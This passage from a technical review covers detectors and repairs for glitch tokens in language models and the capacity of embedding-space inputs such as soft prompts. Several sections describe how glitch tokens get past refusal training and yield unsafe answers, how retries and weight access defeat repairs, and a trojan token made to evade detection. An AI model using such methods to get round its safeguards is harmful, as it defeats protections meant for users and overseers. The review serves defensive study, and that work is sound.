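Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7 7B. Its training data are open, so they could compare the indicators with how often each token occurred in the first pass through the data. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude. The indicators therefore give some idea of how common a token was in training, as well as identifying tokens that never occurred.

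Tests of 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. The shortlist of 993 tokens with the shortest input rows contained 175 of them, or about 92%, and testing only the shortlist takes about 3,000 prompts instead of 149,000. About 18% of the shortlisted tokens were confirmed as under-trained, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest. The choice of indicator makes little difference here, since shortlists drawn up with five versions of it contained between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens.

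The 16 missed tokens show that an embedding can look ordinary even when the model almost never produces the token. A developer who needs to find every such token would have to test the full vocabulary, which is feasible for a single model. The shortlist is more useful for repeated checks, such as during the small test runs that Land and Bartolo recommend before a full training run.

The 92% figure may not hold for other models. OLMo v1.7 suits the method well because its embeddings are untied and its developers applied weight decay to the whole embedding matrix. A fixed shortlist of 2% of the vocabulary can also be too short. In Qwen1.5 32B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens they tested (83%) as under-trained, so there are probably many more just beyond the shortlist. All the models in the study use byte-pair encoding, and vocabularies built by other methods may have fewer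 leftover fragments.

### GlitchHunter: clusters of embeddings

Li and colleagues' detector, GlitchHunter, requires the embedding matrix and the ability to prompt the model. It relies on the observation that glitch tokens tend to have embeddings near one another. It first links each token to its nearest neighbours in a graph and divides the graph into clusters. It then tests each cluster statistically for glitch tokens, discards the clusters that appear clean, and builds a new graph from the remaining tokens. It repeats this process until the graph stops changing.

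Unlike a search by vector norm, this procedure can find a glitch token whose row has a normal length, if the row lies among those of other glitch tokens. It also needs no list of known unused tokens. But it can miss a glitch token that is isolated or in a cluster of mostly normal tokens. Li and colleagues report that it needs 73% fewer queries than testing every token, with a precision of up to 99.44% and an average recall of 63.20% over eight models. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the method flags.

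### GlitchProber: activity inside the model

A model can process a token strangely even when the token's embedding looks normal. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of Llama 2 7B when it was asked to repeat glitch tokens and normal tokens. They looked at attention, which determines how much each position draws on earlier ones, and at the small network in each layer. The values in these networks were widely scattered for glitch tokens but tightly grouped for normal ones. The differences were largest from layer 19 of 32 onwards.

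Their detector uses these differences to train a classifier. It prompts the model to repeat each token in a random tenth of the vocabulary and labels the token as glitch or normal according to the answer. For each of these tokens, it also records the internal values in selected layers and compresses them to 75 numbers, which are used to train the classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then sorts the rest of the vocabulary. The detector checks each flagged token by prompting the model to repeat it, and removes the flag if the model succeeds.

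GlitchProber needs access to the model's internal activations, so it works only on models whose weights are available. But it can flag a token with an unremarkable embedding if the token disturbs later layers. In Llama 2 7B, it found 4,446 glitch tokens, while GlitchHunter found 1,955. Across five models, its average recall was 64.47%, compared with 26.52% for GlitchHunter.

Both detectors had a precision of 100%, but GlitchProber would get this score however accurate its classifier was. Zhang and colleagues define a glitch token as one that the model fails to repeat, and GlitchProber discards every flagged token that the model can repeat, which removes all false positives. Without this final check, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, drops from 0.86 to about 0.52. The 0.86 is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where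 a recall of 64.47% and perfect precision give an F1 score of 0.78.

The time saving is more convincing. On a machine with two data-centre graphics processors, GlitchProber took an average of 89 minutes per model, while GlitchHunter took almost 8 hours and an exhaustive search about 27 hours. However, the exhaustive search also made the model spell each token and count its characters, so a search that used only the repetition task would have been quicker.

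### GlitchMiner: looking for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, start from the idea that a model should be unsure what to output when it has to repeat a glitch token. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the vocabulary. If the model puts all the probability on one token, H is 0. If it divides the probability equally among 1,000 tokens, H is about 6.9, using natural logarithms.

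Calculating the entropy for every token would require running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner instead moves from token to token and uses gradients to estimate where the entropy is high. At each step it has a current token c, with embedding e_c, and looks at the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. For each neighbour t, it estimates

H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c),

where the gradient ∇H(c) describes how the entropy changes as the embedding moves away from e_c. It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from whichever has the highest actual entropy. The approximation is good only over short distances, so the search stays among close neighbours. When Wu and colleagues removed this restriction, the method found far fewer glitch tokens. The starting point mattered little.

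Like GlitchProber, GlitchMiner needs the model's weights, because it calculates gradients. It counts a token as a glitch token only if the model's most probable answer is wrong for all three repetition prompts. Wu and colleagues compared it on ten models with a ranking of tokens by embedding length, shortest first, which was their version of Land and Bartolo's method. The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found among the first 1,000 and 2,000 tokens it proposed.

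| Model | Short embeddings, first 1,000 | GlitchMiner, first 1,000 | Short embeddings, first 2,000 | GlitchMiner, first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of ten models | 554 | 612 | 886 | 980 |

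GlitchMiner's average lead at 2,000 tokens is 10.7%, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1, ranking tokens by embedding length finds more glitch tokens at first, but its second thousand candidates include only 271, compared with GlitchMiner's 596. Ranking by length seems to find the least-trained tokens quickly, while GlitchMiner's entropy search also finds tokens that were trained enough to have normal embeddings but still leave the model unsure. Qwen2.5 has so many under-trained tokens that both methods keep finding them.

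The comparison may be unfair to Land and Bartolo's older method on Gemma. Wu and colleagues describe that method as a search for short embeddings, but for models with tied embeddings, such as the Gemma family, Land and Bartolo use the distance from unused tokens.

Searching by entropy can also miss tokens that a model gets wrong with high confidence. ChatGPT, for example, consistently turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". Such a token may have low entropy, so GlitchMiner would give it a low priority, although it could still find the token while searching nearby.

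### GlitchQuiz: testing every token

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a test of repetition, spelling and counting. Members of the same group later applied it to whole vocabularies for GlitchPatch. The test does not rely on assumptions about embeddings or internal activity. It requires only the vocabulary and the ability to prompt the model, except when testing tokens that no text produces.

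GlitchQuiz can therefore find tokens that all the weight-based methods would rank as normal, including common words that the model cannot spell. It also tests incomplete characters, which Land and Bartolo and GlitchMiner exclude. For these tokens, whose bytes do not form valid text, Tang and colleagues define the correct spelling as a list of the bytes and the correct count as the number of bytes. A model may never have learned to give either answer, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of how often the fragment appeared in training.

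Tang and colleagues report that GlitchQuiz outperforms earlier detectors. But if any token that fails one of GlitchQuiz's own questions counts as a glitch token, an exhaustive run has perfect recall by definition, so other detectors can at best match its recall.

### Were the detectors scored on the same definition?

Each of these studies defines a glitch token differently, so their precision and recall figures can't be combined into one ranking. Four of them tested versions of Llama 2 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the counts from three of these show how much the definition matters.

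| Study | What counts as a failure | Failures found in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in all three prompts | 20 of the 639 shortlisted tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Most probable answer wrong in all three prompts | 532 of the first 2,000 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong answer to a single prompt | 6,425 of all 32,000 tokens |

Of the studies in the table, only Zhang and colleagues tested every token. Land and Bartolo used the base model, while the others used the chat version. Even with these differences, a definition that covers a fifth of the vocabulary must include many tokens that the model handles correctly when the question is worded differently. Wu and colleagues therefore require a token to fail in several prompts.

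Prompt wording can affect the count of glitch tokens more than the number of tasks does. If Li and colleagues' similarity figure is the usual ratio of shared tokens to all tokens in either set, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 had only about 3,200 glitch tokens between them. The total was this low even though Li and colleagues count a token if it fails any of three tasks, which should give a higher total than repetition alone. They showed the model worked examples and began the answer for it, whereas Zhang and colleagues only asked it to repeat the token, which gives a chat model more opportunities to add or change something.

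GlitchHunter's results vary even more between studies. Its average recall is 63.20% in the study that introduced it and 26.52% in GlitchProber's comparison. Its precision is 100% in that comparison, but when Wu and colleagues looked at its first 1,000 proposals for each model, they found an average of 41 glitch tokens. The studies used different models and definitions, and they may have scored the results at different stages. A method that proposes whole clusters and then tests them can produce a final list of only glitch tokens even if most of its proposals are normal tokens.

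Wu and colleagues provide the best comparison of the three because they applied one definition to all the methods. But they counted successes among a fixed number of proposals, which measures how efficient a search is but not what share of all glitch tokens it finds. They also left out GlitchProber because it needs a labelled sample. A fuller comparison would label every token in a model under one strict definition and test each detector against those labels. Tang and colleagues have labelled the full vocabularies of ten models, but they used the labels to compare repairs.

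### What these methods miss

None of the weight-based methods works directly on a closed model, so Land and Bartolo tested strings that were likely to cause trouble in related open models. They asked closed models to reformat code and copy the strings in it exactly. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many strings from open models with the same tokenizer. For Claude 2.1, they searched the published vocabulary for long tokens contained in even longer ones, and some of these caused errors. None affected Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer.

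A scan with a fixed list of strings is weak evidence of safety. The security scanner garak includes such a test, which prompts a model to repeat known glitch strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". A model with a newer tokenizer may split that string into several ordinary tokens and repeat it easily, so passing the test does not rule out under-trained tokens in the model's own vocabulary.

Tokens that are fragments of characters can be ranked by their embeddings like any others, but the usual test cannot verify them because a text prompt cannot contain a lone fragment. Wu and colleagues exclude these tokens, arguing that they pose no real-world risk. This underestimates the risk, since Jang and colleagues made models fail by joining two incomplete tokens into valid text.

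Those failures also depended on a combination of tokens, and every detector described here examines tokens one at a time. Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens can form about 16 billion ordered pairs. The exhaustive search in the GlitchProber study averaged roughly a second per token. At that speed, testing every pair would take more than 400 years on the same machine. A practical search therefore has to limit which pairs it tries, as Jang and colleagues did by focusing on incomplete characters from different writing systems.

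Finally, the weight-based indicators assume that no one has changed the embeddings since training, but anyone who distributes an open-weight model can change them before release. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* describes a token designed to sabotage the model it is transplanted into while evading outlier detection. An embedding that looks untrained is therefore good evidence that a token is under-trained, but a normal appearance may be the result of tampering.

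## Whether glitch tokens weaken refusal, and how they are repaired

A model that cannot repeat a string is unreliable, but this weakens its safeguards only if the string also leads it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Land and Bartolo raised that possibility, and two later studies with the same lead researchers measured it. For prompts with glitch tokens, the first found an average unsafe rate of 96%, and the second found 23%.

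### From strange activity to failed refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests that produce activations typical of ordinary text. If a glitch token pushes the activations outside their usual range, the model may refuse less reliably.

Glitch tokens produce measurably unusual activity inside models. In Alibaba's Qwen-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that attention values lay mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral 7B the gap was smaller, with values of around 0.5 and 0.7. Fan, Li and Li (2026) reported in *GlitchCleaner* that the two kinds of token in Mistral 7B differed much more inside each layer's small networks than in attention, and that the difference grew towards the output.

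These measurements do not establish that the input was out of range. Both groups sorted tokens by whether the model repeated them correctly. The last layers determine the answer, so tokens that lead to different answers must produce different activity there, whatever the cause. A large difference in the first layers would be better evidence, but Zhang and colleagues found the differences concentrated in the later layers. Both groups asked the models only to repeat tokens, so they did not observe how glitch tokens affect refusals.

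Even if the activity is out of range, the result need not be dangerous. A model that cannot process its input may produce nonsense or an unrelated answer, in which case the attack has failed. Li and colleagues found that random characters and spelling mistakes were the most common symptoms. In one of their examples, an older OpenAI model answered sensibly when asked about the game studio Nitrome. When they deleted the space before the name, the model received "TheNitrome" as a single token and wrote about curry dishes.

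An attack succeeds only if the model understands the request and still fails to refuse it. Tang and colleagues' *GlitchPatch* study provides some evidence that models usually still understand the words around a glitch token. It placed glitch tokens in ordinary sentences and asked three models questions that depended only on the neighbouring words. Before any repair, the models answered between 87.4% and 91.6% correctly. Models should therefore also be able to read the rest of a harmful request. But a model that can do this should also be able to recognise the request as harmful, so the glitch token would have to disrupt refusal more than comprehension. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and how often.

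### Two very different results

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that simple ways of using glitch tokens got past the safety training of many models. The average unsafe rate fell from 96.36% to 2.87% after they repaired the tokens with their own method, GlitchEdit. The bypass carried over to other model families and tokenizers, and to commercial products and moderation systems. The researchers notified nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

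Transfer between tokenizers complicates the explanation, because a string that is one under-trained token in one model is often several ordinary tokens in another. If the string still weakens refusal in the second model, a single badly trained embedding cannot be the reason. Some vocabularies may share under-trained tokens, since developers build them from similar web pages and code. The pieces may also form a sequence that never appeared in training, like the pairs in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Or an odd string may affect refusal however the model tokenizes it.

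In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues followed the earlier protocol, using 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. Each request contained a glitch token drawn at random from all those they had detected in that model. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without repair and after each of four repairs, which are explained later in this section.

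| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 21.2 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 |

Tang and colleagues describe the 23.4% rate as reproducing the earlier findings. Both results show that glitch tokens can lead to unsafe responses, but this rate is only a quarter of the earlier one.

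The choice of tokens probably explains part of the gap. A random draw includes many mild cases, such as tokens that a model can repeat and spell but whose letters it miscounts. Tokens that the model cannot repeat make up 49% of the detected set in Mistral 7B, 57% in Qwen3.8 and 63% in Llama 3.1 70B. If only these tokens weakened refusal, and did so at the first study's rate of 96%, the unsafe rates would be about 47%, 55% and 61%. The measured rates are far lower, so even these tokens must often leave refusals intact. A rate of 96% would require a more disruptive selection of tokens or some other difference in the test.

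GlitchEdit's results also suggest that the tokens differed between the two studies. GlitchEdit removed 97% of the unsafe responses in the first study but 62% in the second, where the random sample included many tokens that it could not repair.

The choice of models also affects the unsafe rate. Mistral 7B has the highest rate of the three, although it fails to repeat the smallest share of its glitch tokens. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest rate and fails to repeat the largest share. Three models are weak evidence, but they suggest that the strength of a model's refusal training may matter more than how badly it handles the tokens. A set of models with weak refusal training would raise the average unsafe rate, but their training would have to be much weaker than Mistral 7B's to account for the whole gap.

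The difference between 23% and 96% could also come from different rules for what counts as unsafe. A judge that counts every response except a refusal as unsafe will include nonsense, so repairing the tokens would lower the rate partly by removing the nonsense. Judging errors are too small to explain the difference, since GPT-5.6-Terra's labels matched those of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 responses.

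Repeated attempts could have a similar effect. If each glitch token had an independent 23.4% chance of producing an unsafe response, trying twelve tokens would produce at least one such response for 96% of requests. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because some requests are harder to get past a model than others, so reaching 96% would take more attempts. An attacker who can try again is therefore a greater risk than a 23% success rate per attempt suggests.

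### What the repair comparison shows about tokenization

The second study has no results for the same requests without a glitch token. Models answer some harmful requests even in plain wording, so glitch tokens may not account for all of the 23.4%.

The results for GlitchPatch supply some of that evidence. This repair gives the model a different sequence of tokens for the same string, leaving the text of the request and the model's weights unchanged. The unsafe rate still fell by 70% in Mistral 7B, 78% in Qwen3.8 and 76% in Llama 3.1 70B, so most of the unsafe responses depended on how the string was tokenized. If the models had answered these requests only because their refusal training was weak, changing the token IDs should have made little difference. Tang and colleagues also chose the replacement tokens by testing repetition, spelling and counting, not by whether they produced more refusals.

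The rate of unsafe responses for repaired tokens is probably lower than 6.1%, because that average includes tokens that GlitchPatch could not repair. If the unrepaired tokens kept causing unsafe responses at each model's original rate, the rate for repaired tokens would be about 4% in Mistral 7B and between 2% and 3% in the other two models.

This comparison still does not measure the increase over a plain request, because the odd string remains in the prompt after the repair and might make a model more or less likely to refuse even when the model reads it correctly. Measuring the full effect would require testing the same requests without the string. Testing them with an ordinary word in its place would also help, since any irrelevant insertion might change the response.

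It is also unclear whether refusal weakens because the token is poorly trained. Splitting a well-trained token into an unusual sequence of tokens can weaken refusal too. GlitchPatch's replacements are also unusual sequences, so its benefit might be underestimated. A better control would split normal tokens in the same way and measure how often the model still refuses.

The unsafe rates after repair are too low for the judge to measure precisely. It disagreed with the human annotators on 7% of the sample, but classed only 6.1% of responses as unsafe after repair. The large drop from 23.4% is more convincing than the small difference between GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. A response labelled unsafe would also not necessarily have helped anyone cause harm.

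Both studies have the same lead authors, Kunsheng Tang and Peigui Qi, so the second is not an independent replication. It is still fairly good evidence that tokenization can weaken refusal in these three models. The 96% figure is better understood as a result that a favourable choice of tokens, models and scoring might produce than as the chance that any given glitch token will work.

### Why deleting a merge rule fails

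The simplest repair would be to stop the tokenizer from producing the glitch token by deleting the merge rule that creates it. The model would then receive the smaller pieces instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B.

The deletion also damages longer tokens that are built from the deleted ones. In Qwen3.8, the tokenizer has to build the glitch token "rastructure" before it can build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", it splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the test on a word it previously handled correctly.

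Deleting the rules broke more tokens than it fixed in both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens (about 8,100) but caused 9.7% of the normal tokens (about 10,300) to fail, which raised the overall share of failing tokens from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8, that share rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Deleting the rules for the smaller pieces as well broke even more normal tokens.

### Four ways to repair a glitch token

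A usable repair has to change how the model handles a glitch token without changing how it handles other tokens. The four methods do this at different points in the model's computation.

GlitchProber corrects activity inside the model. Zhang and colleagues run a sample of normal tokens through the model and find which values in its small networks are high for more than 99% of the tokens and which are low for all of them. When a glitch token appears, the repair raises values in the first group and reduces those in the second. In Llama 2 7B, it does this in layers 19 to 28. Changing the layers closest to the output made the repair less effective. Zhang and colleagues leave attention alone because changing it could disrupt the connections between words.

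GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's row in the embedding matrix with the rows of nearby normal tokens. It tries different proportions and numbers of neighbours, and keeps the original row if no mixture works. This needs no further training and does not slow the model down, but in a model with tied embeddings it can also affect how readily the model produces the token.

GlitchCleaner adds a small set of trained weights that are active only when the input contains a listed glitch token. For a weight matrix W, the repaired matrix is

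W′ = W + λ(α/r)AB,

where A and B are narrow matrices, r is the number of columns in A, and α sets the strength of the correction. The gate λ is 1 if the input contains a glitch token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues train only A and B, using glitch tokens and the correct answers to questions about them. The additions amount to less than 0.1% of the model's parameters.

GlitchPatch changes only the token IDs. After the tokenizer processes the text as usual, GlitchPatch replaces each listed glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string. It replaces "rastructure" only where the tokenizer's output contains it as a token, so "Infrastructure" remains intact.

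Finding a good replacement takes some searching because there may be dozens of ways to spell a string with normal tokens. The method ranks them by a quick estimate of how reliably the model handles their parts and tests up to eight. A candidate has to pass one test each of repetition, spelling and counting. The method then scores the survivors with a further twelve questions by the formula

U = N_fix/m − κN_reg/m₊ − λΔ/B.

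Here m is the number of questions, and m₊ is the number that the model answered correctly with the original token. The replacement corrects N_fix wrong answers and spoils N_reg right ones. Δ is the number of extra tokens, and B = 8 is the most that the method allows. The weights are κ = 2 for spoiled answers and λ = 0.02 for length.

Suppose a model answers six of the twelve questions correctly with the original token. A replacement corrects five of the six wrong answers, spoils one right answer and adds two tokens. Its score is 5/12 − 2 × 1/6 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.08, just above the required 0.05. If it had not spoiled an answer, it would have scored 0.41. One spoiled answer here cancels out four corrected ones, so the formula favours replacements that do no damage. The best candidate must then pass four more questions, or GlitchPatch keeps the original token.

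### How well the repairs work

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models, with about 265,000 glitch tokens and 1.58 million normal ones in total. They counted a glitch token as fixed if the repaired model passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks.

| Method | Access it needs | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens that began to fail | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations while the model runs | 24.6% | 382 | About 9% |
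| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.4% | 182 | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Layers to which it can attach new weights | 70.7% | 713 | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs before they enter the model | 85.1% | 0 | Under 0.1% |

All four methods leave almost all normal tokens unharmed. GlitchPatch cannot harm any, because it never replaces a normal token. GlitchCleaner's 713 failures are harder to explain, since its gate should be closed when the prompt contains no glitch token. They may come from how Tang and colleagues implemented it.

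The older methods performed better in their developers' own tests. Zhang and colleagues reported an average fix rate of 50.06% for GlitchProber on five models, and Fan and colleagues reported 86.88% for GlitchCleaner on the same five. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fan and colleagues reported 95.09% for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%. Fan and colleagues seem to have tested the repair on the same tokens and prompts they used to train it, which would favour GlitchCleaner. Tang and colleagues worded their prompts differently, so their lower figure is probably a better guide to how well the repair generalizes.

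The comparison favors GlitchPatch because the method chooses replacements by testing the same three abilities that determine the final score, although with different prompts. But GlitchPatch also came first in the three tasks closer to real use, where average accuracy was 45.2% without repair, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch.

It still fails on some glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8, 5% of them have no possible replacement, usually because they are single bytes or other short units. For about another 5.6%, the best candidate did not score high enough. The list of replacements works for only one version of a model, so the developer has to repeat the search after fine-tuning the model or changing its vocabulary. The search took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors.

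Repairs inside the model can affect its other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GlitchProber lowered Llama 2 7B's score on a general knowledge test from 45.3% to 41.7%, and its score on school mathematics from 31.5% to 30.1%. Fine-tuning the whole model to repeat glitch tokens lowered the two scores much further, to 22.9% and 23.8%. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GlitchProber hardly affected most models but reduced Yi-6B's mathematics score from 40.7% to 11.2%, while GlitchCleaner reduced it only to 40.5%.

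Estimates of GlitchProber's speed also differ. Fan and colleagues' simple version ran at less than a fifth of the original model's speed, whereas Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 9%. The slowdown therefore seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

GlitchPatch had little effect on standard benchmarks. Across the ten models, 489 questions, or about 1.5%, contained a token that it replaced. The replacement turned five wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones. This suggests that glitch tokens in ordinary questions rarely affect whether a model answers correctly.

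### Repairing a token and restoring a refusal

Fixing more glitch tokens does not always prevent more unsafe responses. GlitchCleaner fixes 70.7% of glitch tokens and GlitchEdit fixes 58.4%, but the rate of unsafe responses in the safety test was 15.6% with GlitchCleaner and 8.8% with GlitchEdit.

The difference may come from where the methods act. GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch replace the unusual vector before it enters the first block, so the whole model processes an input closer to those it saw in training. GlitchCleaner leaves the original vector unchanged and corrects the later layers, using weights trained to answer simple questions about the token. This could teach the model to spell a string without restoring its normal response to a harmful request. That explanation would fit the idea that unfamiliar input vectors interfere with refusal. However, Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit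 targets unsafe behaviour directly, which could also explain its advantage. GlitchPatch's result is easier to interpret because its search did not consider safety.

All four repairs can protect a hosted service, where users normally control only the text. GlitchPatch is especially convenient there because the operator can add or remove it without changing the model.

These repairs offer no lasting protection against someone who holds the weights. That person can run the model without GlitchProber, GlitchCleaner or GlitchPatch, since all three are additions to it. If the developer applies GlitchEdit before release, the repair is part of the weights, but the holder can overwrite the repaired row of the embedding matrix. The holder can also leave the matrix unchanged and feed the first transformer block a vector that doesn't correspond to any token, or remove the model's safeguards by other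 methods that don't use glitch tokens.

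## Embedding-space inputs: what they are and what they can carry

An embedding-space input is a vector that takes the place of a token's embedding, so it must have the same number of dimensions. It need not match any row of the embedding matrix or even lie near one. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, also put no limit on the magnitude of these vectors, because they wanted to find a model's worst possible behaviour.

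Embedding-space inputs allow a much wider choice than tokens do. In Llama 3.1 8B, picking one of the 128,256 tokens takes log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits of information. An embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, usually stored with 16 bits each, so specifying an arbitrary vector takes 65,536 bits, as many as specifying a sequence of about 3,860 tokens.

The 65,536 bits measure storage, not how much the model can use. Two vectors that differ only in the last digit of one number are technically different inputs, but the model will almost always treat them alike. Only experiments can show how many of the bits affect the output.

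### Soft prompts and prompt tuning

Most embedding-space inputs in the research literature are soft prompts, which began as a way to adapt a model to a task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) wanted to avoid fine-tuning and storing a separate copy of a large model for every task, so they froze the weights, put a short run of adjustable vectors in front of the embedded text, and trained only those vectors.

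Let P be the soft prompt, a table of k vectors with d numbers each. The training examples are pairs of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, whose tokens are yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂ and so on. Prompt tuning looks for the P that minimises

L(P) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢⱼ | P, xᵢ, yᵢ₁ … yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁),

where N is the number of examples and p is the probability the frozen model gives to the next correct token. This is the ordinary training loss of a language model. The difference is that the gradient adjusts P and leaves the weights alone.

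Suppose we want a model to answer English questions in French. One training pair might be "What colour is snow?" and "La neige est blanche." Without a soft prompt, the model is likely to answer in English and gives "La" a probability of perhaps 0.01, which adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss. The gradient shows how to change each number in the soft prompt P to make "La" more likely. If repeated small changes raise its probability to 0.9, its contribution to the loss falls to 0.11.

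If the training set contains hundreds of different questions, storing the sentence about snow in P would help with only one of them. A change that makes French more likely in general helps with all of them, so the search should tend towards that. Researchers can check whether it has by testing P on questions left out of the training set. A soft prompt optimised over many questions and tested on others is a universal perturbation. A soft prompt optimised for a single question can't be checked this way, and it might have switched the model to French or only stored one French sentence. This is why answer-forcing is a concern when researchers use soft prompts to test for hidden knowledge.

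Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on eight language-understanding tasks with T5, a family of Google models. It did worse than fine-tuning in the smaller models but matched it in the largest, which has 11 billion parameters, while training over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. A soft prompt of five vectors for that model has 20,480 parameters. Even a single vector gave good results in the largest model, and using more than 20 brought only small gains in models of any size.

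### How much one vector can carry

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many output tokens a person can dictate by controlling one input vector. Each trial used a random string of tokens as the context and an unrelated random string as the target, so the model could not guess the target from the context. Fort searched for a change to the context's embeddings that would make the model continue with exactly the target. Fort defined capacity as the target length at which half the searches succeed. Despite the word "activations" in the title, all the detailed experiments changed the vectors immediately after the embedding lookup, so they used embedding-space inputs.

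In Pythia-1.4B, one vector determined about 128 output tokens, and this number grew in proportion to the number of vectors. When the same change had to produce a different target after each of several contexts, the maximum target length shrank in proportion to the number of contexts, so with eight contexts each target could be only about an eighth as long. A universal perturbation therefore has little capacity to specify a separate answer to each of many questions, but this does not limit a shared effect such as a switch to French.

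The vector did not have to be next to the text it controlled. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, placing up to about 100 random tokens between them did not weaken the effect. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight tokens of output.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how long a text a frozen model can reproduce from one vector. They searched for a separate vector for each text and counted a length as reachable if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,568 tokens on text from published books. It did equally well on fan fiction that appeared after the model's release, so it was not relying on memorised books. With random dictionary words, the limit dropped to 792 tokens.

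The model can predict some of the book text from its general knowledge of English, so Kuratov and colleagues also counted how many more tokens it predicted correctly with the vector than without it. The table lists this gain for random words beside Fort's counts.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Random tokens dictated, Fort | Tokens gained on random words, Kuratov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
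| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 61 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 77 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 144 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 135 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | not tested | 295 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | not tested | 623 |

The two studies agree well, given their different tests. Kuratov and colleagues probably got higher counts because real words are easier to predict than random tokens, and because they let the search run longer. Both studies found that Pythia-2.8B holds slightly less than Pythia-1.4B, although its vectors are wider. Llama 3.2 1B holds about twice as much as Pythia-1.4B with vectors of the same width. Vector width alone therefore does not determine how much a model can use. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use more of each vector.

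Bits measure a vector's capacity better than tokens do. One vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty about a text by an average of 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 bits for random words. These figures are close even though the book passages were twice as long, so the limit is on information rather than length. The model could reproduce a text perfectly if its uncertainty about the text without the vector was below this limit. For texts above the limit, the vector still removed about the same amount of uncertainty.

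These figures are about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. Fort found similarly that controlling one bit of output took 15 to 25 bits of input in the Pythia models and 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1, so these models used 2% to 7% of the input bits. The percentages are lower bounds on what the models could use, because a better search might find vectors that carry more.

Even a few per cent is a lot compared with a token. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, Fort needed about eight text tokens to fix one token of output, while one free vector fixed 24, so a vector controlled about 200 times as much output as a text token. Per bit, though, text was more efficient. Controlling one bit of output took about 8 bits of text, compared with 22 bits of vector. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The method for finding text chose one token at a time and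 never revised it, so a more thorough search would probably have increased text's advantage.

The vectors are hard to interpret. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same text from different starting points, they got vectors that pointed in very different directions and were hardly more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the straight line between two working vectors produced errors. Each text seems to have many separate solutions, so a filter that looked for one known vector would miss the others.

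The amount of text that input vectors can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. A soft prompt of ordinary length can therefore hold a complete answer to a question, even one the model could not have answered unaided.

### What a soft prompt cannot make a model do

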